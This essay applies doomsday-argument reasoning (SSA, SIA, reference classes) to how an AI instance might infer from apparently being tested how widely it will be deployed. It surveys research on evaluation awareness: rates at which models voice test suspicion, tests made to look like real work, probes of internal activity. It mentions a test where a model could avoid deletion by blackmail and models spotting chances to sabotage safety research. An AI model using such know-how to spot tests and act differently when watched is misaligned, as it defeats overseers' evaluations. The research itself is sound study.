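Models don't volunteer a suspicion in most tests, but when they do, it can be much stronger evidence of a test than an answer to a direct question, because they so rarely volunteer one outside tests. This is the most favourable evidence for premise 1. An instance of GPT-5.2 that wrote "this may be an alignment test" could reasonably multiply its odds for Small by a few dozen, provided the other premises held.

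Other models would give it much less. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam volunteered suspicion about as often in the developer's own safety tests as on deployment prompts, except in one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. If s and f are nearly equal, the factor is close to 1. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the experiment as an evaluation in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition, so s may often be small too.

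The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as suspicion. A March 2026 post by OpenAI uses the wider term *metagaming* for any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scene the prompt describes. OpenAI's researchers confirmed metagaming by hand in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. Williams and colleagues' monitor for metagaming flagged 0.12% of real conversations. These rates are all low, but over a billion deployed episodes, the difference between 0.01% and 0.12% is more than a million false alarms.

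### When the present looks invented

Averages like these can hide a single mistaken belief that causes false alarms across much of a model's work. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes what happened when a writer of a nonfiction newsletter about AI asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nearly finished piece. The model's instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, but Gemini was convinced that this date was in the future. It doubted that GPT-5 existed and decided to treat the newsletter as fiction. In another chat about recent news, it denied its own existence.

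The writer wanted an edited newsletter and was not testing Gemini. Gemini's training data probably ended before the events in the newsletter, which would make true reports about the present look invented. The post gives examples rather than a rate, so we can't estimate f from them. But they show how f could be high for ordinary work, because every customer who mentions the current date may set off the same reaction.

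A cue of this kind could even mislead the model by arousing suspicion more often in deployment than in tests. Tests before release happen fairly soon after training, but customers may use the model for years, and the date will look stranger to it each month. If the date aroused suspicion in 10% of tests and 40% of deployed episodes, suspicion would favour Large by a factor of 1.6.

A model can also notice that a scene is artificial without recognising it as a test. Google DeepMind examined Gemini's reasoning in three sets of invented scenarios, including one where the model could avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. When Gemini noticed the artifice, it sometimes suspected a safety test or a trap, and sometimes a puzzle or role-play with no real consequences. All of these scenes were tests, but customers also set puzzles and ask for role-play, and helping them is real work. An instance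 that notices something artificial therefore still has to consider how often customers would produce the same thing.

### Tests that look like real work

Developers have a reason to reduce s, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues take real conversations between users and an earlier model, keep everything up to one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. These are tests, since nobody is waiting for the reply. When they tried the method with GPT-5.2, the separate call classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, slightly less than the 5.38% of real conversations it classified that way.

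For tests like these, s is about the same as f, and the instance sees nothing that distinguishes its episode from real work. If half of the million tests in the worked example were replayed conversations and half were traditional tests, the factor would fall from 9.5 to about 5.3. If all of them were replayed, the factor would be about 1, and an instance would get no evidence about D however many tests the developer ran.

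Coding work is harder to imitate because it depends on files and programs outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues took records of jobs by OpenAI's employees and had another model invent the outside programs' responses. A judge then compared a real ending with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult sources such as the original record, a copy of the code and past responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

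*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion of the surroundings from suspicion of the task. The Institute compared real sessions from its own use of AI models with simulated sessions of similar tasks, and models labeled the two "evaluation" at similar rates. The models could still pick out scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, often because the stakes were unusually high. The password among the invoices is also suspicious because of what the instance could do with it. An instance may easily notice such tests while missing all the routine ones.

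A prompt can also claim to be real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a deployment still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were being evaluated. Their suspicion was correct, because the researchers were running an experiment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists pairs of opening lines, in which one line announces a real user and the other an evaluator. An instance that knows researchers write such lines should give little weight to a claim that its user is real.

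### What an instance could count

An instance that runs for only one episode is tested either once or not at all. It therefore can't observe that it is "usually" in tests, just as someone who has drawn a single ball from an urn can't observe that most of the balls in it are gold.

Lasting memory doesn't solve this if the developer runs all of its tests before release. The model's first ten episodes will then be tests whether customers later use it a million times or a billion. Suppose an instance keeps notes on ten jobs, all of which were certainly tests. Once it knows that the notes cover those first ten episodes, the fact that they were tests adds no evidence about scale. Under SSA, being so early still favours Small by a factor of 500, but that factor applies only once. If the instance instead treated the jobs as ten independent draws, it would mistakenly multiply ten factors of 500 and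 get about 10²⁷ in favour of Small, enough to overwhelm almost any prior.

Much the same holds if the instance doesn't know when it started. Suppose every instance lasts for ten episodes, all of them either before release or after it. From ten tests, the instance can then conclude only that it is running before release. Half of all instances on Small and 1 in 1,001 on Large run before release, so ten tests favor Small by the same factor of 500 as one test.

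An instance that makes mistakes can still learn more from further episodes. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, one episode that looks like a test gives a factor of about 8. If the errors are independent, two give about 100 and three about 400, because it becomes very unlikely that all of them are false alarms. The factor then levels off at 500. If the errors have a common cause, such as a model's tendency to treat the real date as false, an instance that misreads its first job will probably misread the next nine, so ten suspicions are little more evidence than one.

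The instance could learn more from a tally if the developer scattered a fixed number of tests at random through the model's whole life and the instance worked throughout that life. In 500 episodes, it would then expect about 250 tests on Small and probably none on Large. Without using SSA, it could estimate the share of episodes that are tests, as a pollster would. But a tally from the first month shows only that month's mix.

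The notes might also be misleading. When a test replays a real conversation, the instance sees earlier replies that look like its own, but another model wrote them for a user who has since left.

Training can make a model habitually suspect that it is being tested, even if it remembers no particular episode. OpenAI tracked its model o3 through a stage of training that rewarded it for solving difficult tasks by trial and error. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 voiced awareness that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI was not training it on alignment tasks. Li and colleagues, citing Anthropic's account of Claude Sonnet 4.5, report a rise from 20% to 80% over training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* partly blames developers who train their models on evaluations, which teaches the models the patterns that evaluations share.

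This kind of habit doesn't reflect how often the model will be tested. The developer finishes most of the training before anyone knows how many customers the model will have, and the same training would produce the same habit in Small and Large. If the habit makes the model suspicious of everything, it raises f along with s, so each suspicion is weaker evidence of a test.

A model's internal activity may also carry information about tests that never reaches its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models, and in all six the classifiers told test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished evaluations from real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's findings about Claude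 Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of test transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The developer can use such readings to estimate s, but an instance can reason only from information it can bring to mind.

Developers' reports are probably the best source an instance has, and it may have read some in training. But they mostly describe its predecessors, and the rates change. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more than earlier models, so an instance that used an older model's s and f could be badly wrong about its own. The reports can also help an instance estimate D directly. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, and these were only samples. If an instance knows how heavily customers used the last few models, that is a better guide to its own deployment than one suspicious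 password.

### A conversation with Claude Opus 4.7

A user asked Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's coding tool, how likely it was that their conversation was part of an evaluation. The user then submitted the exchange to a discussion site, which automatically rejected it under its rule against machine-written text. The exchange illustrates how many different estimates an instance can produce from the same evidence, though a single transcript proves nothing about how models reason in general.

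The model started with a 5% to 10% prior probability that it was being tested, because tests are a small share of its traffic. It treated the question itself as the strongest evidence of a test, since ordinary users rarely ask it. As evidence against a test, it cited persistent memory files about past work, including a laptop's sleep problem, which would have taken a tester some effort to invent. Its final estimate was 35%.

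When the user then asked about variants, the model put the probability of a test at 0.65 if the user had an Anthropic email address, 0.55 if there had been no memory files, and 0.10 if the conversation had begun with twenty turns of fixing a program. The user suggested that tests would outnumber real uses by orders of magnitude in a count of all such prompts. The model guessed that real users ask this question 10 to 100 times a year and that testers ask it a thousand times as often, which gave 0.999. It replied that few of those tests would include such a detailed personal history, lowered its estimate to about one half, and finally endorsed 0.45.

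The steps don't fit together well. To go from 0.999 to 0.45, the surroundings must favour real use by a factor of about 1,200. But when the model earlier compared the conversation with and without its memory files, the files accounted for a factor of only about 2. The email address and other details of the setting might add something, but hardly a factor of several hundred. The move from 0.35 to 0.45 looks more like a compromise between two numbers than the result of a calculation.

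The count estimates how many episodes containing this question are tests, within one world whose numbers the model takes as known. Both the user and the model called it "SIA", but the self-indication assumption (SIA) compares worlds that contain different numbers of observers. An instance that already knew T and D would have no such comparison to make but could still do the count.

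## Which episodes should be counted

Under premise 2, the instance reasons as though it were a random draw from all of its own model's episodes. That choice set the totals in every calculation so far. The instance could instead have included episodes from its training or from other models, or counted only the episodes that closely resemble this one.

The difficulty predates the doomsday argument. John Venn pointed out in 1876 that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was the chance that a consumptive Englishman aged fifty would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty and consumptives have different death rates, and it isn't obvious which applies to him. Hans Reichenbach later named this the *problem of the reference class*.

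For the human doomsday argument, Bostrom lists four candidate classes: all conscious entities, all those with a conception of their birth rank, all those intelligent enough to understand the argument if someone explained it, and all those aware of it. He considers the problem unsolved and serious for anyone who believes the argument.

The list applies fairly well to episodes. A class of all conscious entities would include humans and animals, but might exclude the model. A class of those that understand their position would include episodes in which a model knows that developers test models and customers use them. A class of those able to follow the argument would include any sufficiently capable model, whoever built it. The narrowest class would include only episodes in which a model actually wonders whether it is being tested.

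### The worked example under other counts

If the tests are the same under both hypotheses, the Bayes factor is still the ratio of the two totals, so the instance can compare classes by adding up their members. Small has a prior probability of 1% in every row.

| What the instance counts | Size of class on Small | Size of class on Large | Bayes factor for Small | Probability of Small afterwards |
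|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and deployed episodes | 2 million | 1,001 million | 500 | 83% |
| The same, plus 100 million training episodes | 102 million | 1,101 million | 11 | 10% |
| Tokens, with long tests and short deployed episodes | 102 billion | 2,100 billion | 21 | 17% |
| Tokens, with short tests and long deployed episodes | 102 billion | 100,002 billion | 980 | 91% |
| Only episodes that raise the possibility of a test | 268,180 | 448,000 | 1.7 | 1.7% |
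| Only episodes with the same evidence as this one | equal | equal | 1 | 1% |

The second row adds training. In one common kind of training, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Each attempt is a scored episode, much like a test. If the instance counts 100 million of these as tests, the chance of being in a test is 99% on Small and 9% on Large, and the factor drops to 11. The factor drops to 11 even if the instance can tell that it is in an ordinary test rather than in training, because the training episodes still enlarge the class on both hypotheses. With 10 billion training episodes, the factor would be only 1.1.

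It's hard to see why an instance should count a test but ignore a late training attempt with the same text. The last million attempts before the developer stops training come from a model almost identical to the finished one, and a training task can contain the same generic company and stray password as a test. Leaving out early attempts is more reasonable, because the developer changes the model throughout training and an early version may behave quite differently from the finished one.

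The unit in the third and fourth rows is the *token* instead of the episode. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that models read and write. Suppose a test takes 100,000 tokens because the model works through a long task, and a deployed episode takes 2,000 because customers mostly ask short questions. Tests then take up 98% of all tokens on Small and nearly 5% on Large, and the factor is 21. If the lengths are the other way round, with short quiz questions as tests and long programming jobs as real work, the factor rises to 980. Counting tokens can therefore strengthen or weaken the argument, depending on what customers do with the model.

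The number of episodes can depend on what counts as one. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. A dot can notice a change in its owner's email or calendar and act without a prompt. If one run of such an agent lasts for months, it is a single episode from first input to last output, even if it finishes a thousand jobs in that time. A million agents that each finish a thousand jobs would amount to 1 million deployed episodes (Small) if the instance counts runs, or 1 billion (Large) if it counts jobs.

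The fifth row is the class of episodes in which a model wonders about being tested. It uses the rates at which GPT-5.2 raised the possibility unprompted, 26.8% in tests for scheming and 0.018% in real conversations, and assumes that all million tests are for scheming. The same rates gave a factor of 300 earlier, when the instance counted all episodes and treated its own suspicion as the evidence. Every member of this class is suspicious, so suspicion can't help the instance choose between Small and Large. The only evidence left is that the suspicion is correct, which is true of nearly every member on Small and 60% of members on Large, giving a factor of about 1.7. An instance usually can't confirm that its suspicion is correct, so its actual evidence is usually weaker than that.

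### A class chosen at will

One response is that none of these counts is wrong. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom attributes a view of this kind to John Leslie. To find out how many red balls an urn contains, you have to decide whether dark pink counts as red, but either decision gives you a well-defined question you can answer from your draw. Likewise, Leslie thinks that someone interested only in the future of two-armed humans may count only two-armed humans.

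Bostrom objects that this freedom soon produces absurd forecasts. Suppose you count everyone born on your birthday or after 2002. If births continue after 2002, you will be extremely early in this class, so by this reasoning you should expect them to stop. An instance of a model could likewise count only the episodes that run today or after next New Year. If 10,000 run today and 500 million would run after New Year, the instance gets a factor of about 50,000 in favour of the developer retiring the model before then. It would get this factor on any day of the year, whether it was in a test or a real job.

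Leslie replies that the prior probability is very low in such cases. On ordinary evidence, humanity was extremely unlikely to end in the week you were born, so raising that probability by even a large factor leaves it small. Bostrom answers with a case where the prior isn't extreme. Suppose you think humanity has a 25% chance of dying out before 2100, and you are sure that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same moment. You could count all humans or only those who know about Crick and Watson. The prior is 25% either way, because the two groups end together, but the two counts give different final probabilities for the same event.

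The instance with the accounts has this problem too. Suppose 90% of tests and 10% of deployed episodes come with files attached. If the instance counts all episodes, its factor is 500 and the probability of Small ends at 83%. If it counts only episodes with files, there are 1 million on Small and 100.9 million on Large, so its factor is 101 and the probability of Small ends at about 50%. The instance can't hold both conclusions, and its prior and evidence, which are the same in both calculations, don't favour either count.

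*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a joke on the essayist Gwern's website, applies the method to the doomsday argument's own popularity. Users of the discussion site LessWrong had mentioned the argument 44 times in 16 years. By Gott's rule, we should expect another 44 mentions, which at the same rate would take 16 years and end in 2041. The 95% range runs from one more mention, in late 2025, to 1,716 more, in 2649. The piece also reports that Alexey Turchin, writing in 2018, counted people who believe in the doomsday argument. He took 1993 as the start of the class, which made it 25 years old, and got an end date of 2043.

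The agreement between 2041 and 2043, presented in the joke as a marvel, depends on the starting dates. Turchin also names Carter as the first member of the class, in 1973. Counting from then, the class was 45 years old in 2018, and the same rule gives 2063. Turchin notes that Carter couldn't use the method, since the discoverer of an argument is not a random member of the class of people who know it. Excluding him is sensible, but it shows how much judgement goes into a calculation that appears to need only two dates.

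### Observer-moments

Bostrom's own solution is to sample *observer-moments*. He defines an observer-moment in *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, as a brief time-segment of an observer. Under the *strong self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

His simplest case is Mr Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. Mr Amnesiac spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and he can't remember how long he has been anywhere. At any moment he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in Room 1, because two thirds of his moments are there. A moment can last five seconds or five minutes, as long as all moments have the same length.

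Bostrom suggests measuring that length by the amount of thought and experience rather than by clock time. If two computers ran similar minds, the faster one would produce more observer-moments per second. He also wonders whether clearer or more focused moments should have more weight. For a language model, counting tokens seems the closest practical equivalent, which is a reason to take the third and fourth rows of the table seriously. If focus matters as well, a test in which the model reasons at length about a suspicious password might outweigh many trivial requests from customers.

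In cases like the worked example, Bostrom's formula for observer-moments reduces to the earlier calculation, with totals taken from the chosen class. The formula works with any class, so it doesn't determine which one to choose.

The reference class may now differ from moment to moment. Bostrom returns to the coin-tossing machine that makes a black-bearded man and, on heads, a white-bearded one too. Each man now spends an hour in the dark and an hour in the light. If all these hours belong to one class, a man who sees that his beard is black still gives heads a probability of 1/3. But if the moments in which a man knows his beard is black form their own class, he sees a black beard in all of them however the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

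The instance can avoid its conclusion about the scale of deployment in the same way. At the start of the episode, it hasn't opened the firm's files. Later, it has found the password and concluded that it is in a test. If it then counts only moments that have correctly reached this conclusion, every member of the class is in a test under both hypotheses. The Bayes factor is 1, and the probability of Small stays at 1%.

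This has an awkward result. Before opening the files, the instance counts all opening moments and concludes that, if the episode turns out to be a test, Small has a probability of 83%. A few thousand tokens later it learns that the episode is a test, and it now gives Small 1%. Bostrom's defence is that the instance has lost a fact as well as gained one, because it can no longer truthfully think "this is a moment that hasn't looked yet". That is correct, but it seems a weak reason for such a large change when the instance still has the whole text of the episode available. Bostrom claims only that using separate classes is rationally permissible, not that it is required, so someone willing to accept the doomsday argument may go on counting everyone together.

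Bostrom also sets a lower limit on the class. The narrowest class contains only the moments you couldn't tell apart from your own, which is the last row of the table. He rejects it because it would make much of cosmology impossible. In a large enough universe, a few deluded observers will measure almost any value for the temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. If we count only observers who see what we see, our measurement of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero can't favour a theory on which nearly everyone sees 2.7 over one on which only the deluded do. Such observers exist on either theory, and all of them see 2.7.

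An instance that counted only the narrowest class of episodes would be unable to learn ordinary facts about its users. Suppose it receives the single word "olá" and wonders whether most of its users write in Portuguese or only one in a million does. It should think that Portuguese speakers are probably common. But with a billion deployed episodes, somebody will almost certainly send "olá" in either case, so an instance using the narrowest class learns nothing from the message. It therefore can't use that class as a general policy, and if it uses the class only to avoid conclusions about D, it needs a reason for the exception.

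Bostrom suspects that choosing a reference class between the narrowest and the widest will always be partly subjective, as choosing a prior is. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* tries to reason about such cases without a reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom instead proposes judging an argument by how little it depends on the choice of class. The inference from our temperature measurement holds for almost any class wider than the narrowest, but the doomsday argument needs a class wide enough to include distant descendants very unlike us, whom a reasonable person may decline to count.

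The instance's argument is stronger than the human one in one respect. Bostrom allows that doomsday reasoning counts more strongly against a future full of people very similar to us. Deployed episodes all come from the same model, and developers try to make tests resemble them, so an instance has less reason to exclude them. But even without the narrowest class, the Bayes factors in the table range from 1.7 to 980. None of them favours Large, so the direction of the shift is fairly stable, but its size varies widely. With a prior of 1%, the size determines whether Small ends up likely.

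### Other models as outsiders

So far, nearly all the classes have contained episodes of only one model. This may violate the *no-outsider requirement*, which Bostrom sets out in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of his book. Under this requirement, a calculation must include all the beings who really belong in the reference class.

Bostrom explains this with an example about alien civilisations. Suppose you know the universe contains a million small civilisations, with 200 billion people each, and a million large ones, with 200 trillion people each. Humanity is one of these civilisations, but you don't know whether it is small or large.

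First, you estimate from ordinary evidence how likely it is that humanity is small. Say that this is 5%.

Next, you take into account that you are human, treating yourself as a random draw from everyone in the universe. You were 1,000 times more likely to be human if humanity is one of the large civilisations, because it then has 1,000 times as many members. This lowers the probability that humanity is small to about 0.005%.

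Finally, you update on being among the first 200 billion humans. This is certain if humanity is small and has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is large, so the odds move back by the same factor of 1,000, returning you to the 5% you started with.

Someone who counts only humans skips the middle step and wrongly arrives at 98%. Bostrom credits the point to Dennis Dieks, who published it in 1992, and says others later demonstrated or rediscovered it.

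Suppose developers have built 1,000 models, 900 Small and 100 Large. An instance knows these figures but not which model it belongs to.

| What the instance takes into account | Its model is Small | Its model is Large |
|---|---|---|
| The proportion of models | 90% | 10% |
| This is an episode of one of them | 2% | 98% |
| The episode is a test | 90% | 10% |

The 900 Small models have 1.8 billion episodes between them, while the 100 Large ones have just over 100 billion, so a random episode almost certainly belongs to a Large model. But every model has 1 million tests, so there are 900 million tests of Small models and 100 million of Large ones, and a random test has a 10% chance of belonging to a Large model. This is the same as the proportion of models that are Large, so being tested gives the instance no reason to depart from that proportion.

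The same cancellation works for an instance that knows its own model's name and has evidence about that model's prospects. If that evidence gives Small a probability of 1%, belonging to this model rather than to one of the other 999 lowers the probability to about 0.002%, and being in a test raises it back to 1%. The instance only needs to know how other models fared and to count their episodes, so it doesn't need the self-indication assumption.

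The factor falls sharply even if the class contains only one other model instead of a thousand. Suppose that model is a predecessor that had 1 million tests and 1 billion deployed episodes. The class then has 1,003 million episodes if the present model is Small and 2,002 million if it is Large, so the factor falls from 500 to 2, and the probability of Small ends at 2%.

So much depends on whether the episodes of other models belong in the reference class. Bostrom argues that intelligent aliens belong in our reference class if they aren't too different from us, and two successive models from one developer are probably more alike than humans and aliens. An instance may also be unsure which version of a model it is, and it can hardly exclude episodes that might include its own. But Leslie rejects the no-outsider requirement. Bostrom suspects this is because Leslie thinks we may choose the class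 freely. An instance that wants to keep premise 2 unchanged would have to defend a similar view. It would then face the problem with attached files, where the same prior and evidence led to two answers.

Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected that if you apply the doomsday argument to the minutes of your life since you first heard of it, you should expect to die before finishing their article. Bostrom replies that the prior probability of dying in the next half-hour is tiny, and that this use of the argument ignores everybody else. We know roughly how long other people live, so the fact that the present minute seems early is no reason to expect an early death. An instance could use a record of how heavily customers used earlier models in the same way that a person uses a table of life expectancies.

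### When the proportion is unknown

The cancellation requires knowledge of the other models. Bostrom points out that merely suspecting aliens exist doesn't weaken the doomsday argument if we know nothing about how many of their civilisations are small. Our early position would then be a reason to think small civilisations are more common than we had thought.

Suppose an instance thinks it equally likely that 900 of the 1,000 models are Small or that 100 are. Before it considers its own position, the chance that its model is Small is 50%. There are 1 billion tests in either case, but about 102 billion episodes if most models are Small and 901 billion if most are Large. Being in a test therefore favours "mostly Small" by a factor of 8.8, which raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to 90%. The chance that the instance's own model is Small rises to 82%.

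The shift is real but limited. If the class had contained only its own model, the instance would have gone from 50% to 99.8%, a change in the odds by a factor of about 500. With other models included, the factor for its own model is about 4.5.

The more uncertain the instance is about the other models, the more of the original argument holds. If it thought that the 1,000 models must be either all Small or all Large, perhaps because a single law or chip shortage would limit every developer, the factor would be 500 again. The other models would then provide no independent information, because the instance would be as uncertain about them as about itself. Each model whose history the instance already knows reduces this uncertainty.

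### The record of real deployments

For a few models, D can be roughly estimated from public information. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI announced that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, as Denar's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно* reports. In December it repeated the figure and, according to Mediasat, added that more than 100 million people pay for the service.

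A model's episode count depends on how many conversations each user starts and what share of them the model handles. If each user starts five conversations a week and one model handles a tenth of them for six months, that model would have about 16 billion deployed episodes in ChatGPT alone. With one conversation per user each week and a hundredth of the traffic, it would have about 300 million. A model with a substantial role in ChatGPT is therefore close to Large or well beyond it.

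Such a deployment can be short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to retire it from ChatGPT in October. At this rate of use, six months is long enough for billions of episodes. A model retired from ChatGPT may also remain in use elsewhere, for instance in other companies' software.

GPT-6.1 Astra is an example from the other end of the range. OpenAI tested it and then dropped the planned launch in September 2026 because, as Denar reports, it too often went outside its intended scope. A day later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model that did better on this point than its predecessor. If an instance of Astra had inferred from a test that it would never have many public users, it would have been right, at least about that launch, but an instance of Sol that reasoned the same way would have been wrong. The two models differed in how they behaved in the tests, which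 is ordinary evidence and belongs in the prior.

One reason these examples don't reveal the proportion of Small models is that the market keeps changing. The company announcements collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 1.2 billion in 2026. A model that handled a tenth of the traffic in late 2026 had about twelve times as many users as one with the same share in 2023, so the history of older models may be a poor guide to the deployment of a new one.

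The other reason is that the public hears mostly about released models. A developer may test many versions of a model and release only one. Suppose it tests ten versions a million times each, releases the last, and customers use that version a billion times. If each version counts as a separate model, 90% of the tests are of models that will never be deployed. If an instance in one of these tests can't tell which version it is, it should be 90% confident that its version won't be deployed. If all ten versions count as one model, that model has 10 million tests and a billion deployed episodes, and every tested instance belongs to a widely deployed model. Both descriptions fit the same events, so an instance has to decide what counts as "my model" before it can estimate how widely customers will use it.

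## What the self-indication assumption says instead

In every calculation so far, the instance with the accounts gave Small a probability of 1% before looking at its episode. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), that probability should already be lower, because Large contains about 500 times as many episodes as Small, and so about 500 times as many instances that this one might be.

### The calculation in two steps

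The instance first takes into account that it exists as one of the model's episodes. It multiplies each side of the prior odds by the number of episodes, T + D, which is 2 million on Small and 1,001 million on Large. Odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 99,099, and the probability of Small falls from 1% to about 0.002%.

The AI then learns that its episode is a test. The chance of this is T / (T + D), which is 1/2 on Small and 1/1001 on Large, as it was under SSA. The odds move back toward Small by a factor of about 500, and the probability of Small returns to 1%.

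The cancellation doesn't depend on these numbers, because the total number of episodes both multiplies and divides:

prior × (T + D) × T / (T + D) = prior × T

Once the instance knows it is in a test, D matters only if it affects the number of tests. The table compares the two assumptions in several cases, with Small starting at 1% in each.

| What the instance knows | Probability of Small under SSA | Probability of Small under SIA |
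|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet about its episode | 1% | 0.002% |
| It is in a test, with 1 million tests on both hypotheses | 83% | 1% |
| It is in a test, with one test per 1,000 deployed episodes and no others | 1% | 0.001% |
| It is in a test, with 1 million tests on Small and 10 million on Large | 34% | 0.1% |
| It is in a test, with 10 million tests on Small and 1 million on Large | 90% | 9% |
| It is doing real work | 0.5% | 0.001% |

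The third row covers the case where testing grows in proportion to deployment. An instance that accepts SSA then learns nothing about scale from being in a test, but one that accepts SIA should favour Large by a factor of 1,000, because Large has a thousand times as many tests for it to be in. The pessimistic conclusion under SSA and the neutral one under SIA therefore both depend on premise 3, that the number of tests is about the same at any scale.

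SIA also strongly favors hypotheses with more testing. Under SSA, an instance that finds itself in a test gives 46% each to Small and Heavy testing, the latter being the hypothesis with a billion tests and a billion deployed episodes. Under SIA, the instance multiplies the same priors by the number of tests under each hypothesis, which gives Heavy testing 91%, Large 9% and Small about 0.1%. The instance should then be almost sure that the model will have a billion deployed episodes, and fairly sure that it had badly underestimated how much its developer tests.

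### Episodes that only look like tests

An instance that might be wrong about being in a test has to count every episode that would look like one. With s and f again the chances that a test and a real job look like tests, SIA multiplies each prior by

sT + fD

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, there are 850,000 suspicious-looking episodes on Small and 50.8 million on Large. Under SIA, the fact that this episode looks suspicious therefore favours Large by about 60 to 1, and the probability of Small falls from 1% to 0.02%. Under SSA, the same evidence raised it to about 8%. Almost all the suspicious-looking episodes on Large are false alarms, but this instance might still be in one of them.

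The ratio s/f, which limited how far suspicion could favour Small under SSA, doesn't limit this effect. If the larger deployment had a trillion episodes instead of a billion, the factor in its favour would be about 59,000.

Under SIA, a more reliable sign of being in a test moves the answer closer to the prior. If all million tests were for scheming, GPT-5.2's rates of unprompted suspicion would favour Large by a factor of only 1.7, leaving Small at 0.6%, compared with 75% under SSA. If the instance never raised a false alarm, the factor would be 1. So when both hypotheses have the same number of tests and the same rates s and f, no sign of being in a test can favour Small under SIA, however reliable it is.

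### Why the choice of class stops mattering

Under SSA, the answer depended heavily on which episodes the instance included in its reference class. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) shows that this dependence disappears if you accept both SSA and SIA. SIA multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the size of the reference class, and SSA then divides by it. This leaves the prior multiplied by the number of observers who have your evidence. The class only has to include all of those observers.

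Small therefore stays at 1% even if the instance adds 100 million training episodes to its count or measures tests in tokens, as long as testing is the same on both hypotheses. It also stays at 1% whether the instance counts all episodes or only those with files, so the attached files are no longer a problem. The no-outsider requirement is no longer important either, because adding other models' episodes makes no difference to an instance that knows which model it belongs to.

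Neal thinks the best reason to reject the doomsday argument is that it depends on the choice of reference class. Bostrom compared this choice to choosing a prior. Neal replies that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, whereas the choice of a reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if anything. He thinks it unreasonable for such a judgement to affect our beliefs about whether our descendants will colonise the galaxy.

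### From Dieks to Olum

According to Olum, Dennis Dieks was the first to discuss the idea behind SIA. In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) distinguished two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the probability that we find ourselves in a species with a very large total population, which falls when we learn how early we are. The more basic one is the probability that history contains such a population, without assuming that we are part of it. Learning how early we are does not change this second probability.

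The instance's 1% is open to the same confusion. If it comes from the model's price and the developer's plans, an outsider could have reached the same figure, and it describes the model's history. SIA then lowers it to 0.002%, and the test raises it back to 1%. But the instance might instead mean the probability that it, having found itself running, belongs to a model with a small deployment. That figure would already include SIA's first step, so the test would raise it to 83%. An instance that has only absorbed a vague expectation of success from its training may not know which of these its 1% is.

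Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock defended SIA in 1999, and Olum later defended it at greater length. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, reports that Dieks himself had strong reservations about SIA and preferred to argue that knowing when you live changes your prior by exactly the amount needed to cancel the doomsday shift. Ćirković replies that this might work against Gott's version of the doomsday argument, which concerns lengths of time, but that against the Carter-Leslie version Dieks has to take account of the number of observers on each hypothesis, which amounts to using SIA.

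*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) includes a person's birth rank in her description from the start, so no factor proportional to N, the total number of humans, appears. If you left the rank out, that factor would appear, but a second factor of 1/N for the rank would cancel it. Either way, the likelihood is proportional to 1/N, as in the doomsday argument. A defender of SIA would probably object that one of the two factors of 1/N already treats the person as a random draw from all humans, which is the step in dispute.

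### Why existing might be evidence

The cancellation is simple arithmetic, and even Ćirković considers it beyond doubt. The first step, which treats merely existing as evidence for a larger number of observers, is harder to justify.

Olum answers by imagining a large pool of subjects, each in a separate waiting room. An experimenter tosses a fair coin, picks ten subjects at random if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. Suppose you are picked. You were 100 times more likely to be picked if the coin landed tails, so you should be 99% confident that it did. If you then see that your room is among the first ten, your confidence should return to 50%.

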